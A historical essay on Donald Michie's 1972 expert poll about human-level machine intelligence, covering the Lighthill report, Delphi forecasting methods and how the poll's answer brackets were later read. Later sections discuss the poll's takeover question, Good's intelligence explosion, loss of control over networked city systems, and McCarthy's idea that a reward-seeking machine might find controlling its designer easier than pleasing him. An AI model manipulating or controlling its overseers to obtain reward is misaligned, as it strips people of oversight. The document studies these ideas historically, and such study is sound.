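# Expert polls on human-level machine intelligence in the early 1970s

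## Machine intelligence and technology forecasting in 1972

In the early 1970s, researchers in Britain and the United States asked groups of experts when computers would match human intelligence and when less capable machines would arrive. Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh, polled sixty-seven British and American computer scientists in 1972. A year later, a team from Lockheed and Stanford Research Institute ran a longer exercise about specific products. Other panels of the period forecast robots and automated factories. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so those forecasts can be checked.

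"Machine intelligence" was the usual British name for what is now called artificial intelligence. The field was small and about twenty-five years old, counting from Alan Turing's 1947 paper "Intelligent Machinery", as both its supporters and its critics did.

### What the programs could do

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in *Nature*, reviewed the state of the art and reported the poll results. Michie was an advocate with a laboratory to defend, but he was fairly frank about what did not work.

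One of its success stories, already old by then, was Arthur Samuel's program for checkers (draughts in Britain). The program looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position, and worked backwards on the assumption that both sides would play their best. Suppose one move allows the opponent replies worth 3 or 9 points to the program, and another allows replies worth 5 or 6. The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the program, so the second move is better because it guarantees 5 points instead of 3. The program also improved with experience, and eventually played as well as a good county player, far better than Samuel himself. Michie thought this helped to discredit the idea that you only get out of a computer what you put in.

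Language was much harder. Terry Winograd, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had written a program that could hold a typed conversation in English about coloured blocks on a simulated table. It carried out commands to stack blocks, asked for clarification when a command was ambiguous, and answered questions about what it had done earlier. It could not handle other subjects, and Winograd used two sentences to show why. In one, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence; in the other, because "they" advocated revolution. Any adult reader can tell that "they" are the councilmen in the first sentence and the women in the second, but only by knowing a good deal about councils, demonstrations and politics. Michie called machine translation a graveyard of well-financed projects, because its builders had assumed that a machine could translate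 a text without understanding the subject.

The strongest practical result came from chemistry. DENDRAL, developed by Joshua Lederberg and Edward Feigenbaum, worked out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of the molecule's fragments. For certain classes of organic compound it did better than post-doctoral chemists. By Michie's figures, the formula of one ether in the tests fits 11,428,365 possible structures. DENDRAL cut these to 22,366 by applying its stored chemical knowledge to the mass spectrum. Adding the number of methyl groups in the molecule, measured with a different instrument, left a single candidate. Programs needed such knowledge to avoid what researchers called the "combinatorial explosion": the number of possibilities grows so fast with the size of a problem that no computer can search them all.

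A robot at Stanford Research Institute planned how to push boxes between rooms and was supposed to revise its plan if something went wrong. At Stanford University, a separate institution, a machine could assemble a car's water pump from two main pieces, a gasket, and six screws, without vision, using mechanical feedback. Michie's own group at Edinburgh had programs that packed simple objects, recognised a limited set of things by sight and stacked rings on pegs. These tasks seem modest next to expert chemistry. Michie's explanation was that a lifetime of practice makes every human being a grandmaster at moving around and handling objects, so people don't realise how difficult it is.

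Michie listed seven abilities that a system with general intelligence would need, such as forming an internal model of its surroundings, planning with that model, recovering from failure and working out its own approach to a new goal. The Apollo guidance computer, which had taken astronauts to the Moon and back, scored well on only one of them, since its programmers had written a routine for every probable situation. A trip to the tobacconist and back would be harder for a machine, because the stairs might be blocked or the door locked. By 1972 each ability existed in some experimental system, and some systems had most of them. Drawing general rules from particular cases, which Michie thought central to intelligence, was the least understood of the seven.

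Michie concluded that complete working models "at the most primitive level" now seemed not very far off. He saw no objective basis for estimating how long it would take to get from there to near-human performance, so he collected opinions instead.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The British statistician Good (1965) looked well past human-level machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that one could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument requires each improvement to make the next one achievable, which Good's definition does not guarantee.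 Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, but added the proviso that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Michie's circle knew this argument well. Good and Michie had been close friends since their wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park. The historian Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found Good's paper among the readings that Michie chose for a meeting in June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como. Ten men, mostly machine intelligence researchers, met there to discuss the social implications of their work. Some of the sixty-seven respondents to the poll may not have read Good, but a question about machines taking over would not have surprised people in the field.

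### The Lighthill report

While Michie was preparing the Serbelloni meeting, British funding for the field was coming under review. The Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI work and wanted an outsider's opinion. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* names Brian Flowers, then head of the council, as the person who requested it. Flowers asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting people, including Michie and Good, and dated his report July 1972.

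Lighthill (1972), in *Part I Artificial Intelligence*, saw respectable if disappointing progress in two areas: advanced automation, which aimed to replace people in particular tasks, and the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. A third activity, which Lighthill labelled "Building Robots", was supposed to join them into one science. It meant making devices that imitate human abilities, such as coordinating hand and eye or solving common-sense problems, without doing any useful job. Lighthill judged this work harshly, arguing that programs worked when people had given them detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject, and that attempts at anything general ran into the combinatorial explosion. The general-purpose program that researchers coveted seemed "as remote as ever".

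Lighthill and Michie disagreed little about the facts. Both admired DENDRAL, attributed its success to its stored knowledge, and named the combinatorial explosion as the main obstacle. But Michie saw DENDRAL as a source of mechanisms for a general theory of intelligence, while Lighthill saw it as another specialised success and expected the specialities to separate and join chemistry, engineering or psychology. Lighthill warmly praised Winograd's program in a postscript, but it needed a large computer even to converse slowly about blocks, and he thought it would fail on a wider subject.

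The survey also records some forecasts from 1972. "Able and respected scientists" had written to Lighthill that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale store of knowledge, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by the year 2000. Lighthill plainly found these letters embarrassing. He believed that those who had studied attempts at general problem-solving had generally reached a different conclusion, that nobody should expect highly general learning systems with a large knowledge base in the twentieth century. He refused to speculate beyond that century.

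The council had the text in 1972 but did not publish it until the following year. The survey was printed with replies from four other scientists in the booklet *Artificial intelligence* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which a catalogue record dates to April 1973. Michie's *Nature* article, published that February, cites the survey as forthcoming. The poll's respondents therefore answered in 1972, before the survey was in print. Michie, however, knew it was coming. Powell quotes a letter from February 1972, four months before the Serbelloni meeting, in which Michie complained that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it".

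Lighthill made no costed recommendations, and the published version left out all specific comments on British research, but the report still did considerable damage. A later overview attached to the online edition, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), *Lighthill Report*, describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academic leaders, including the funding body, that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but nobody attempted another major British programme until a review meeting in September 1982, whose findings fed into the government's Alvey Programme. According to Powell, Michie's work drew particular criticism and Michie's funding suffered. In June 1973 Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory faced Lighthill in a televised debate at the Royal Institution in London.

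### Polls and Delphi studies

In 1972 there were two main ways to collect expert forecasts. The simpler was a one-shot poll, which Michie used. The organiser sends out a questionnaire, each person answers once without seeing the others' answers, and the organiser counts the results. This is cheap, and respondents cannot sway each other through the questionnaire, but they also cannot use it to learn from each other, for example when one of them knows of a decisive obstacle.

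Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, lists the familiar problems with putting experts around a table: people defer to the member with the most authority or the loudest voice, they dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public, and they drift towards the majority. Helmer and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had developed an alternative called the Delphi method, which the Lockheed and Stanford Research Institute team would use in 1973.

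*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three basic features of the method. Panel members answer individually and anonymously. The organisers run several rounds and show the panel a summary of each round before the next. At the end they express the group's opinion as a statistic, usually the median.

A small invented example shows how this works. Five experts have to name the year in which a machine will first sort letters by reading handwritten addresses. (Lighthill thought the recognition of handwriting completely out of reach in 1972, so they have something to disagree about.)

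| Expert | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1978 | 1982 |
| B | 1980 | 1983 |
| C | 1985 | 1987 |
| D | 1995 | 1990 |
| E | 2020 | 2020 |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are listed in order, which in round one is 1985. The quartiles are the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way along the list. With five answers, they are the second and the fourth, 1980 and 1995. The interquartile range is the gap between them, here fifteen years. It contains the middle half of the answers and measures how far the panel disagrees.

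The median is used instead of the average because one extreme answer can shift the average a long way. The average of the round-one answers falls in 1991, later than three of the five experts said. If E had answered 2100 instead of 2020, the average would move to 2007, while the median would stay at 1985.

The organisers tell everyone that the median is 1985 and that the middle half of the answers runs from 1980 to 1995, and they invite revisions. In Helmer's version, anyone whose new answer falls outside that range has to give a reason. A moves from 1978 to 1982, which is inside the range, so A doesn't have to give one. B, C and D change their answers slightly. E keeps an answer outside the range and has to write a paragraph explaining it, citing the state of people's handwriting. The median is now 1987 and the quartiles are 1983 and 1990, so the interquartile range has shrunk from fifteen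 years to seven.

When the experts revised their answers, they had seen each other's numbers but no arguments for them. Arguments come in Helmer's third round, when everyone reads the reasons for the extreme answers and revises again. Those who keep an extreme answer must explain why the opposing reasons don't persuade them. In the fourth round, the panel also reads these criticisms and gives its final answers, and the median is the group's forecast.

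Most Delphi studies produced this kind of agreement. *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968) describes an early RAND experiment in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce a country's munitions output by a set amount. Their highest first answer was about a hundred times their lowest. By the fifth questionnaire, the ratio was about three to one. But Helmer mentions a few panels that split into two camps and stayed divided.

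It was much less clear whether the Delphi method made forecasts more accurate. In 1964 RAND staff answered almanac questions with known answers, one group over four rounds with feedback and another over two rounds without it. Brown reports that the feedback group agreed more closely at the end, but its estimates were no more accurate than the other group's second-round answers. In a more encouraging trial, students forecast sixteen economic series for the first quarter of 1966, and those who used Delphi did better than those who used ordinary business methods. But these forecasts were for only a few months ahead and concerned quantities with long statistical records, which did not exist for thinking machines.

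The method spread quickly anyway. In *The Delphi Method*, Linstone and Turoff (1975) estimated that the number of Delphi studies was in the hundreds by 1969 and might have passed a thousand by 1974.

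## How the 1972 poll was made and what it asked

The 1972 poll grew out of the meeting at Villa Serbelloni, which Michie had spent almost two years arranging. Powell traced his correspondence with the Rockefeller Foundation, the American charity that paid for the meeting and hosted it at its conference centre there, back to August 1970. The original title was "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", and in April 1971 the plan covered only threats: unemployment, damage to people's picture of their own intellect, and military dangers. By the time the group met, Michie had changed the title to "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research" and added benefits to the agenda. Powell suspects that Michie, who could see the Lighthill report coming, wanted the field to look useful, which is a reasonable inference from the timing. The new title also suited a questionnaire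 better, since people can estimate when a social consequence will arrive.

The meeting ran from 11 to 15 June 1972. Michie, McCarthy, Cordell Green, Alan Robinson and Peter Landin came from universities. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, Peter Will at IBM and Takayasu Ito at Mitsubishi Electric. The only outsider was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie brought in as a "lay assessor". William Olson, listed in the Rockefeller Foundation's *The President's Review and Annual Report 1972* (1972) as director of the conference centre, thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

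Powell mistakenly places McCarthy at MIT. McCarthy had moved to Stanford in 1962, and in April 1972 he wrote to Michie about the meeting on the letterhead of Stanford University (1972). He doubted that the meeting would achieve much: "We may just waste each other's time." He thought it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way, but saw no hurry to decide how to use them, because researchers would understand the consequences much better once they knew how to build them.

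### From the meeting to the poll

Michie gave the participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last, to see whether five days of discussion had changed anyone's mind. This was a little like two rounds of a Delphi study, except that these experts argued face to face, under the pressures that Helmer wanted to remove. Powell gives no tally from either day.

According to Powell, Michie later distributed the same survey to the sixty-seven computer scientists whose answers he published. Michie told readers of *Nature* only that the poll dated from the previous year, and did not name the pollster. He described the Serbelloni meeting on the same page but did not connect it to the poll. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, an online summary by a group that collects forecasts about AI, therefore left open whether Michie had run the poll.

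Powell's archival work more or less establishes that the form was Michie's and dates from 1972, since it survives in the foundation's archive under his name and with that date. The link between the form and the sixty-seven people polled is less direct, because Powell's source for the wider poll is the *Nature* article, which does not mention the form. But the form and the article share four distinctive items: machines with adult human intelligence, industrial spin-off, whether human culture would be enhanced or would atrophy, and the risk of a takeover. Two unrelated surveys in the same year are very unlikely to have matched so closely. The slip about McCarthy's employer doesn't weaken this evidence, since Powell quotes the form and gives the box and folder that hold it. If Powell has the order right, the sixty-seven answered in the second half of 1972. It is unclear whether any of the Serbelloni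 participants were among them.

At about the same time, three societies with members around San Francisco had agreed to design a separate "Delphi-type questionnaire" about future events in artificial intelligence. Steve Coles of Stanford Research Institute invited readers to help in ACM SIGART's *SIGART Newsletter Number 36* (1972), the October bulletin he edited for an American computing society's special interest group on AI. Coles was also one of the four researchers behind the 1973 Delphi.

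The 1972 poll is easy to confuse with the 1973 Delphi because the Delphi team's paper includes a table that appears to show Michie's results. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, found that this confusion had affected a collection of AI predictions kept by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. The collection listed a survey by "Firschein and Coles" that seems to be Michie's poll counted a second time, and so adds no independent evidence for the result.

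### Why Michie asked for opinions

Michie would have preferred a better method than a poll. In an earlier *Nature* article, he had proposed building a crude "working model" with his seven abilities to test whether machine intelligence was feasible. He wrote that the time needed for the later step to near-human performance was a separate topic.

Another of Michie's examples helps explain why the two questions were separated. Space agencies in the United States and the Soviet Union were considering a vehicle that could explore Mars by itself, which would need all seven abilities. Michie reported that planners thought this would first require ten years of machine intelligence research. That estimate might be wrong, but it had some basis, because engineers can list the tasks a Mars vehicle must do and work out which ones they don't yet know how to do.

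Nobody could draw up such a list for an adult human mind. McCarthy told Michie in the Stanford University letter that the fundamental problems had most likely not been identified yet, and that solving them might take a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's. He said it could take five years or five hundred.

Michie wrote that, for the time being, it was "only possible to record samples of subjective opinion" and to sort out lines of enquiry for later, more objective studies. He presented the poll as a stopgap until objective methods existed. Powell sees in it a desire to apply such methods to social questions, which Michie did want to do eventually. To take the work further, Michie asked for four thousand pounds to fund a two-year study with the Serbelloni group, although Balfour had warned him that the others showed "rather little support" for the idea.

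### The questions

Michie published results for six items.

| Subject | What respondents had to judge | Answers on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level machine intelligence | Years until a computing system exhibits intelligence at adult human level | 5, 10, 20, 50 or more than 50 years |
| Industry | Years until significant industrial spin-off, meaning practical uses that come out of the research | The same |
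| Help for brain science | Years until machine intelligence contributes to brain studies | The same |
| Help from brain science | Years until brain studies contribute to machine intelligence | The same |
| Human culture | What achieving the field's goals would do to human intellectual and cultural life | Enhanced, unaffected or atrophied |
| Takeover | The risk that intelligent machines ultimately take over human affairs | Negligible, substantial or overwhelming |

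The poll may have included other questions, since Michie described his graph as showing "some of the results". Powell's account of the Serbelloni form doesn't mention the two items on brain studies, so Michie may have added them for the wider group, or Powell may have left them out.

The most important item is also the hardest to interpret, because its wording varies. At Serbelloni, Michie asked about machines with "intelligence approximating that of adult humans", but the caption in *Nature* refers to a computing system "exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". A machine can approximate human intelligence without equalling it, so an expert might reasonably expect the first in twenty years and the second in fifty. If the sixty-seven respondents read the Serbelloni wording, which seems likely but isn't certain, the published dates are for a somewhat easier target than the caption suggests.

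Neither version defines adult human intelligence. DENDRAL already beat post-doctoral chemists at identifying some compounds, but no machine could run an errand such as buying tobacco. Two respondents who agreed about the future of computing could have given different answers because one imagined a program that could hold an intelligent conversation and the other imagined a robot that could do any job.

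In a forecast from the same summer, Good instead used a specific milestone. He thought that once a chess program could beat the world champion, the ultraintelligent machine would be no more than five years away. ACM SIGART printed this forecast, citing Michie's August article in *New Scientist*. The best program was rated about 1500 at the time, and Bobby Fischer was rated 2824. Good's reasoning is open to question, but everyone can agree on whether a program has beaten the champion. Later pollsters also tried to be more concrete. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) avoided the phrase "human-level" and asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

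The answer choices cause a separate problem because there is nothing between 20 and 50 years. An expert who expected human-level machines in 1997, twenty-five years after the poll, would choose 20 years if that meant "about 20 years", but would have to choose 50 if it meant "within 20 years". Grace points out that people who had 35 years in mind may have rounded up to 50, which would make the group look more cautious than it was. This gap probably matters more than the difference between "approximating" and "exhibiting", since a small change in wording would rarely change anyone's estimate by thirty years.

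Respondents also had no way to express uncertainty. McCarthy's estimate of between five and five hundred years covers every bracket on the form. Someone with that view had to pick one bracket or leave the item blank, so a considered guess of fifty years can't be told apart from an arbitrary one.

The takeover question is also ambiguous. "Ultimately" sets no time limit, so a person could call the risk substantial while expecting nothing to happen for centuries. It is unclear whether respondents were supposed to assume that human-level machines would arrive. A person could choose "negligible" because they thought such machines were impossible, or because they expected them soon but trusted their designers.

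"Takeover" could also mean several things. McCarthy thought machines were unlikely to develop human goals such as power, because someone would have to program them in. He was more concerned about systems that improve themselves in ways their builders don't understand. If a machine's task is to get its designer to press a reward button, he wrote, controlling the designer may be easier than pleasing him. One respondent might have pictured a robot rebellion and another a machine like this, and their answers would have been counted together.

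### The sixty-seven respondents

Michie described the respondents as British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to" machine intelligence, and gave almost no other information about them. He didn't report how many came from each country, or how many worked in the field rather than close to it. The second number matters because people who build a technology know more about it and also have more reason to be hopeful about it.

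A bigger gap is that we don't know how Michie chose the sixty-seven respondents. Powell found that for Serbelloni, Michie talked about a variety of viewpoints but then mostly invited friends and colleagues. If he chose people for the poll the same way, the respondents probably lean towards those who believed in the research. The poll would then reflect the views of Michie's circle better than those of computer scientists in general, some of whom shared Lighthill's doubts.

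Even so, a poll has an advantage over collecting published predictions. People who announce a date for thinking machines have usually volunteered to do so, and they may well be the most excitable people in the field. People who return a questionnaire have also volunteered, though less publicly. In *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, Stuart compared the poll with a database of published predictions and found that Michie's respondents expected a longer wait, but reasonably treats this as a single data point.

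How much that matters depends on how many people Michie asked, which he didn't report. Suppose 60 percent of the respondents gave a certain answer. If Michie sent out 70 forms and got 67 back, the figure for all 70 people would be between 57 and 62 percent. If he sent out 134 and half came back, it could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent. The missing half might have held similar views but been too busy to reply, or they might have thought the questions too silly to answer.

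Some respondents also skipped items. Stuart's count of the answers on human-level machine intelligence adds up to sixty-three, which Grace also uses, so four of the sixty-seven respondents apparently left that question blank. Their answers could not have changed any percentage by more than about six points. For the takeover question, Michie gave rough fractions "of those replying" without saying how many replied, and those fractions would be much less reliable if only a dozen people answered than if sixty did.

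Despite these gaps, the poll is one of the few early sources of predictions about human-level AI. Grace knew of no other survey on the subject conducted until three decades later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's collection contained only eleven other predictions from before 1980.

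## When respondents expected human-level machines

Sixty-three people answered the question about adult human-level intelligence, and most thought it would take a long time to achieve. Stuart reports how many chose each answer bracket, and the percentages below are calculated from those counts.

| Years until human-level machine intelligence | Respondents | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
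| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 20 | 16 | 25% | 27% |
| 50 | 20 | 32% | 59% |
| More than 50 | 26 | 41% | 100% |

Respondents most often chose the longest time available. Sixteen people, about a quarter of the group, chose 20 years, meaning they thought a machine as intelligent as an adult might be running by roughly 1992. AI Impacts therefore goes too far in saying that almost all the respondents expected to wait over twenty years.

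These answers look cautious next to the best-known forecasts of the period, which *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traced to their sources. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Marvin Minsky, a leading researcher at MIT, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. According to Darrach, other researchers often estimated fifteen years, and all of them agreed that the machine would come. Minsky denied having said it, and another researcher, Bert Raphael, complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The poll is another reason to distrust the article, because only two years later one respondent in sixty-three chose 10 years or less, and nearly three quarters chose 50 years or more.

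*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), the paper on the 1973 Delphi, also includes a table of what appears to be the same set of answers. Muehlhauser reports from that table that 27 percent of respondents chose 20 years or less, 32 percent chose 20 to 50 years and 42 percent chose more than 50. Stuart's counts give 41 percent for the last group, a difference too small to matter. This agreement may not be an independent check, since Stuart doesn't say whether the counts came from Michie's graph or from the table.

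Michie's graph also had curves for industrial spin-off, for contributions from machine intelligence to brain studies, and for contributions from brain studies to machine intelligence. Michie gave no numbers for these curves in the text and didn't comment on them, and the later summaries discuss only the human-level curve, so there is no documented figure for how much sooner the sixty-seven respondents expected industrial uses. Expecting them soon would have been sensible, since Michie's article reports that industrial laboratories in America and Japan were already studying automatic assembly, and that NASA scientists had used a program to ask questions in English about Moon rocks. But these reports don't show what the respondents thought.

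### What an answer of "50 years" meant

The median of the sixty-three answers is the thirty-second, which falls in the 50-year bracket because seventeen people chose 20 years or less and the next twenty chose 50. The four people who skipped the question could not have changed this, whatever they had answered.

Converting that bracket into a number of years is much harder, because the form offered no choice between 20 and 50 years, and its numbers could mean either "within" or "about". For respondents who read "50" as "within 50 years", the bracket begins just after 20 years.

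Respondents who chose the nearest number would have switched from 20 to 50 years when 50 seemed closer. If they compared the numbers by subtraction, they would have switched at 35 years, halfway between the two. Stuart used this cut-off to sort other people's forecasts into Michie's brackets. But people may compare long waits by ratio, so that the step from 20 to 40 years feels about as large as the step from 10 to 20. They would then have switched at the geometric midpoint, the square root of 20 × 50, which is about 32 years. Comparing by ratio seems slightly more natural here because the choices on the form roughly double each time.

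The 50-year answer represents a range that ends at about 50 years, since anyone who expected a longer wait had a separate answer to choose. If the views of the twenty people who chose it were spread evenly over that range, the median would be a little under three quarters of the way along, because the median respondent, the thirty-second overall, is the fifteenth of the twenty.

| How people chose 50 | Waits it covers | Calendar years | Median, if evenly spread |
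|---|---|---|---|
| As "within 50 years" | Over 20 to 50 years | 1992–2022 | 42 years (2014) |
| As the nearest number, by ratio | 32 to 50 years | 2004–2022 | 45 years (2017) |
| As the nearest number, by subtraction | 35 to 50 years | 2007–2022 | 46 years (2018) |

The views were probably not spread evenly, because people like round numbers. *AI timeline predictions*, an analysis of 95 forecasts of human-level AI, found a slight rise at 50 years among the experts but not the amateurs. Most of those forecasters had chosen their own numbers. The counts don't show which years Michie's twenty had in mind. If at least six of them meant 50 years, the true median was 50 years. If at least fifteen meant 40 years or less, the median was at most 40 years, which is shorter than all three estimates in the table.

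### How "50 years" became 2022

Michie's article doesn't give a calendar year for human-level machines. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) added 50 to 1972 to get 2022, in a table that lists the poll alongside eleven later surveys. The entry reads "Median 50y (2022)", with a note that the alternatives were 20 and more than 50 years. The text below the table says that almost a third of the respondents "estimated 2022". Two days later, Grace wrote of the "median fifty-year choice of 2022".

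Grace and AI Impacts knew about the problem with the brackets. Grace had raised the possibility of rounding in the previous paragraph, and AI Impacts warned in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* that the lack of options between twenty and fifty years makes the result less informative. But a bare "2022" looks like a predicted date, when it is the latest date that fits one of the poll's answer options.

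In January 2015, Grace wrote that almost three quarters of the predictions had not yet been shown to be wrong. That figure includes all twenty people who chose 50 years, on the assumption that they had until 2022. But any of them who meant 35 years had expected the machine in 2007 and were already wrong. Only the twenty-six who chose more than 50 years could certainly still be right, so the true share was between 41 and 73 percent.

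Grace's broader point that these researchers were not much more optimistic than those in later surveys is safer. The later surveys mostly had medians of thirty to forty years. All three estimates above for Michie's respondents are longer than that, and even if everyone who chose 50 had meant 35, the result would fall within the same range.

Muehlhauser reported that 32 percent expected human-level machines in 20 to 50 years. This is better than giving a calendar date, but it still treats the numbers on the form as upper limits. A respondent who expected to wait 28 years and rounded down to 20 would be counted in the "20 years or less" group.

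Treating the whole poll as a single prediction lost further information. For surveys of several experts, the collection behind *AI timeline predictions* included only the median expert's date, so sixty-three people counted for as much as one person making a remark in an interview. The analysis therefore missed the twenty-six people who had predicted a timeline of more than fifty years in 1972, and it reported that there were no such predictions before the 1990s. AI Impacts later removed survey results from its version of the collection, explaining in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that a survey median and an individual's public prediction are too different to mix.

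### What a single answer leaves out

Even a form with a box for every year would not have recorded how sure each respondent was. For example, an expert might have seen a 30 percent chance of human-level machines within 20 years, a 20 percent chance that they would take between 20 and 50 years, and a 50 percent chance that they would take longer, perhaps centuries. It is unclear how this expert should have answered Michie's question.

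A respondent might have believed that the yearly chance of a human-level machine arriving was highest in the first 20 years, that the machine was as likely to arrive before the 50-year mark as after it, and that it could take so much longer that the average wait was well over 50 years. That respondent could reasonably have answered 20, 50 or more than 50. Michie asked for an estimated number of years, and nothing in his article suggests that he told people whether to estimate the most likely time, the midpoint or the average, so the same belief could have been counted under any of the three answers.

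Researchers at the time knew how to express this kind of doubt. Muehlhauser quotes a 1959 report in which Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 13 and 30 years. Good said this applied only if people managed it within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. He gave a central guess, a range, and a judgement about whether it would happen within a century, while Michie's form had room only for a central guess.

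Many later surveys asked each person for three dates instead: the years by which they saw a 10, a 50 and a 90 percent chance of human-level AI. Two of the surveys that AI Impacts lists show what this adds. At a conference organised by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2011, the median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Among people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, they were 2023, 2048 and 2080. If the organisers had asked only for the middle date, the two groups would have looked almost identical, two years apart. The 90 percent dates are seventy years apart, because the people at the Oxford conference took the possibility of a very long delay much more seriously. (The surveys also defined human-level AI differently, which may explain some of the gap.)

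Even when a survey asks for probabilities, the wording of its questions can affect the answers. In a 2016 survey, machine learning researchers gave median dates of 2056 or later for a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the same chance, the median dates were 2106 or later when the survey asked about machines taking over particular occupations. This fifty-year difference came from the wording, which could have had a similar effect in 1972, since "adult human level" was left undefined.

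Probabilities would have helped most with the twenty-six people who chose more than 50 years, the largest group and the one we learn the least about from the poll. Some may have expected human-level machines in sixty years and others in five hundred. Still others may have chosen this answer because they thought no machine would ever be as intelligent as an adult, and Michie's form, unlike the 2011 survey, had no "never" option.

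## What respondents said about takeover and human culture

Michie reported the results on takeover and culture in one sentence each, without exact numbers. Of those who replied to the takeover question, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Most respondents thought that achieving the field's goals would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than make it atrophy.

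So about half of the respondents saw a serious risk that machines would end up in charge, and the respondents all worked in machine intelligence or close to it. This is surprising for 1972, when Michie's group was programming a robot to stack rings on pegs. But the result depends on several things that Michie didn't report.

One unknown is how many people answered this question. If sixty-three did, as with the question about dates, and half of them chose "negligible", the share of all sixty-seven who held that view would be between 47 and 53 percent, depending on what the other four thought. If only forty answered, it could be from 30 to 70 percent. People who found the idea silly might have left the question blank instead of choosing "negligible", which would make the group look more worried than it was.

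Michie also offered no answer for a small but real risk. An expert who put the chance of a takeover at 2 percent had to call the risk either "negligible" or "substantial", and either word is defensible when control over human affairs is at stake. AI Impacts correctly describes the respondents as roughly divided between the two, but their views may have differed less than their answers did.

The time span is also missing, and Michie didn't publish how individuals combined their answers, but the totals allow some inferences. If the same sixty-three people answered both the date question and the takeover question, about thirty-one of them saw more than a negligible risk. Only seventeen had chosen 20 years or less for human-level machines, so at least fourteen or so of the worried respondents must have chosen 50 years or more. Those respondents were not worried only because they thought the machines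 were close. Less can be inferred about the other half, because the twenty-six people who chose more than 50 years could have given most of the "negligible" answers or very few of them.

### What "takeover" might have meant

The best evidence of what people around the poll had in mind comes from the Serbelloni meeting, where Michie had already asked about the risk of a takeover. Among Michie's papers, Powell found Cordell Green's outline of the topics discussed there. The risks it lists include a loss of freedom as people hand decisions over to machines, a loss of control because people can't understand complex systems, and automatic networks that run cities without regard for human values. It also lists aids for "political megalomaniacs", new techniques of "social detection, persuasion and coercion" that could support a "democratic tyranny", and "international cut-throat competition in machine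 intelligence".

None of these requires a machine that wants power. People might gradually stop making decisions, or stop understanding the systems that make them. Or people might stay in charge, but with a dictator, an overbearing majority or rival countries using the machines.

Michie's article describes in more detail how people could lose control. The Serbelloni group expected cities to connect the computers that ran their telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banks, schools and hospitals. This would need only ordinary computing. Engineers would probably later give the connected systems the ability to plan and make decisions, using methods developed for robots in space and under the sea. City dwellers might then depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control.

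This scenario makes the poll harder to interpret because it doesn't require a machine with adult human intelligence. A program that runs an electricity grid could be both indispensable and incomprehensible, yet unable to do an everyday errand such as buying tobacco. A respondent thinking of such programs could consistently have chosen "more than 50 years" for human-level machines and "substantial" for the takeover risk. Another, who knew Good's argument about an intelligence explosion, might have pictured machines ruling over people and called that risk negligible, while worrying seriously about dependence. Michie's phrase fits both ideas, and he didn't record which one respondents meant. Green's outline can only suggest what the sixty-seven were thinking, since they may never have seen it.

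Michie printed four countermeasures: auditing computer programs, writing programs that work out what other programs do, developing similar tools for whole systems, and eventually creating programs that teach people how to use intelligent systems. These are sensible responses to a danger that comes from people not understanding their own machines, although a program that explains other programs may itself be hard to understand. Only the auditing could have started immediately with human staff. The other three depended on more research in Michie's own field, which suited him because he was defending a laboratory.

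Green's outline also includes political measures against megalomaniacs: state monitoring, control of access to large databases, and a search for the "critical links in society" where monitoring would be effective. Powell attributes the idea of government control over large data sets to Daniel Bobrow of Xerox. But a government that can watch everyone who uses a large database already has much of what a megalomaniac would want, so these measures could increase the risk of tyranny, which the outline also lists as a danger.

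Michie left the megalomaniacs, the tyranny, the international competition and the proposals for state control out of his *Nature* article. He had only a few paragraphs for the whole subject. He was also trying to protect his funding, and may have preferred to discuss dangers that more research could fix.

### McCarthy's notes for the meeting

In a letter to Michie in April 1972, McCarthy listed eleven points he planned to make at Serbelloni. He thought three familiar science-fiction stories were unlikely to come true.

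In one scenario, robots and people live together as equal partners. McCarthy thought this would not last, because a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent with the next generation of computers. His conclusion resembles Good's, but his argument depends on faster hardware, while Good's depends on machines designing better machines.

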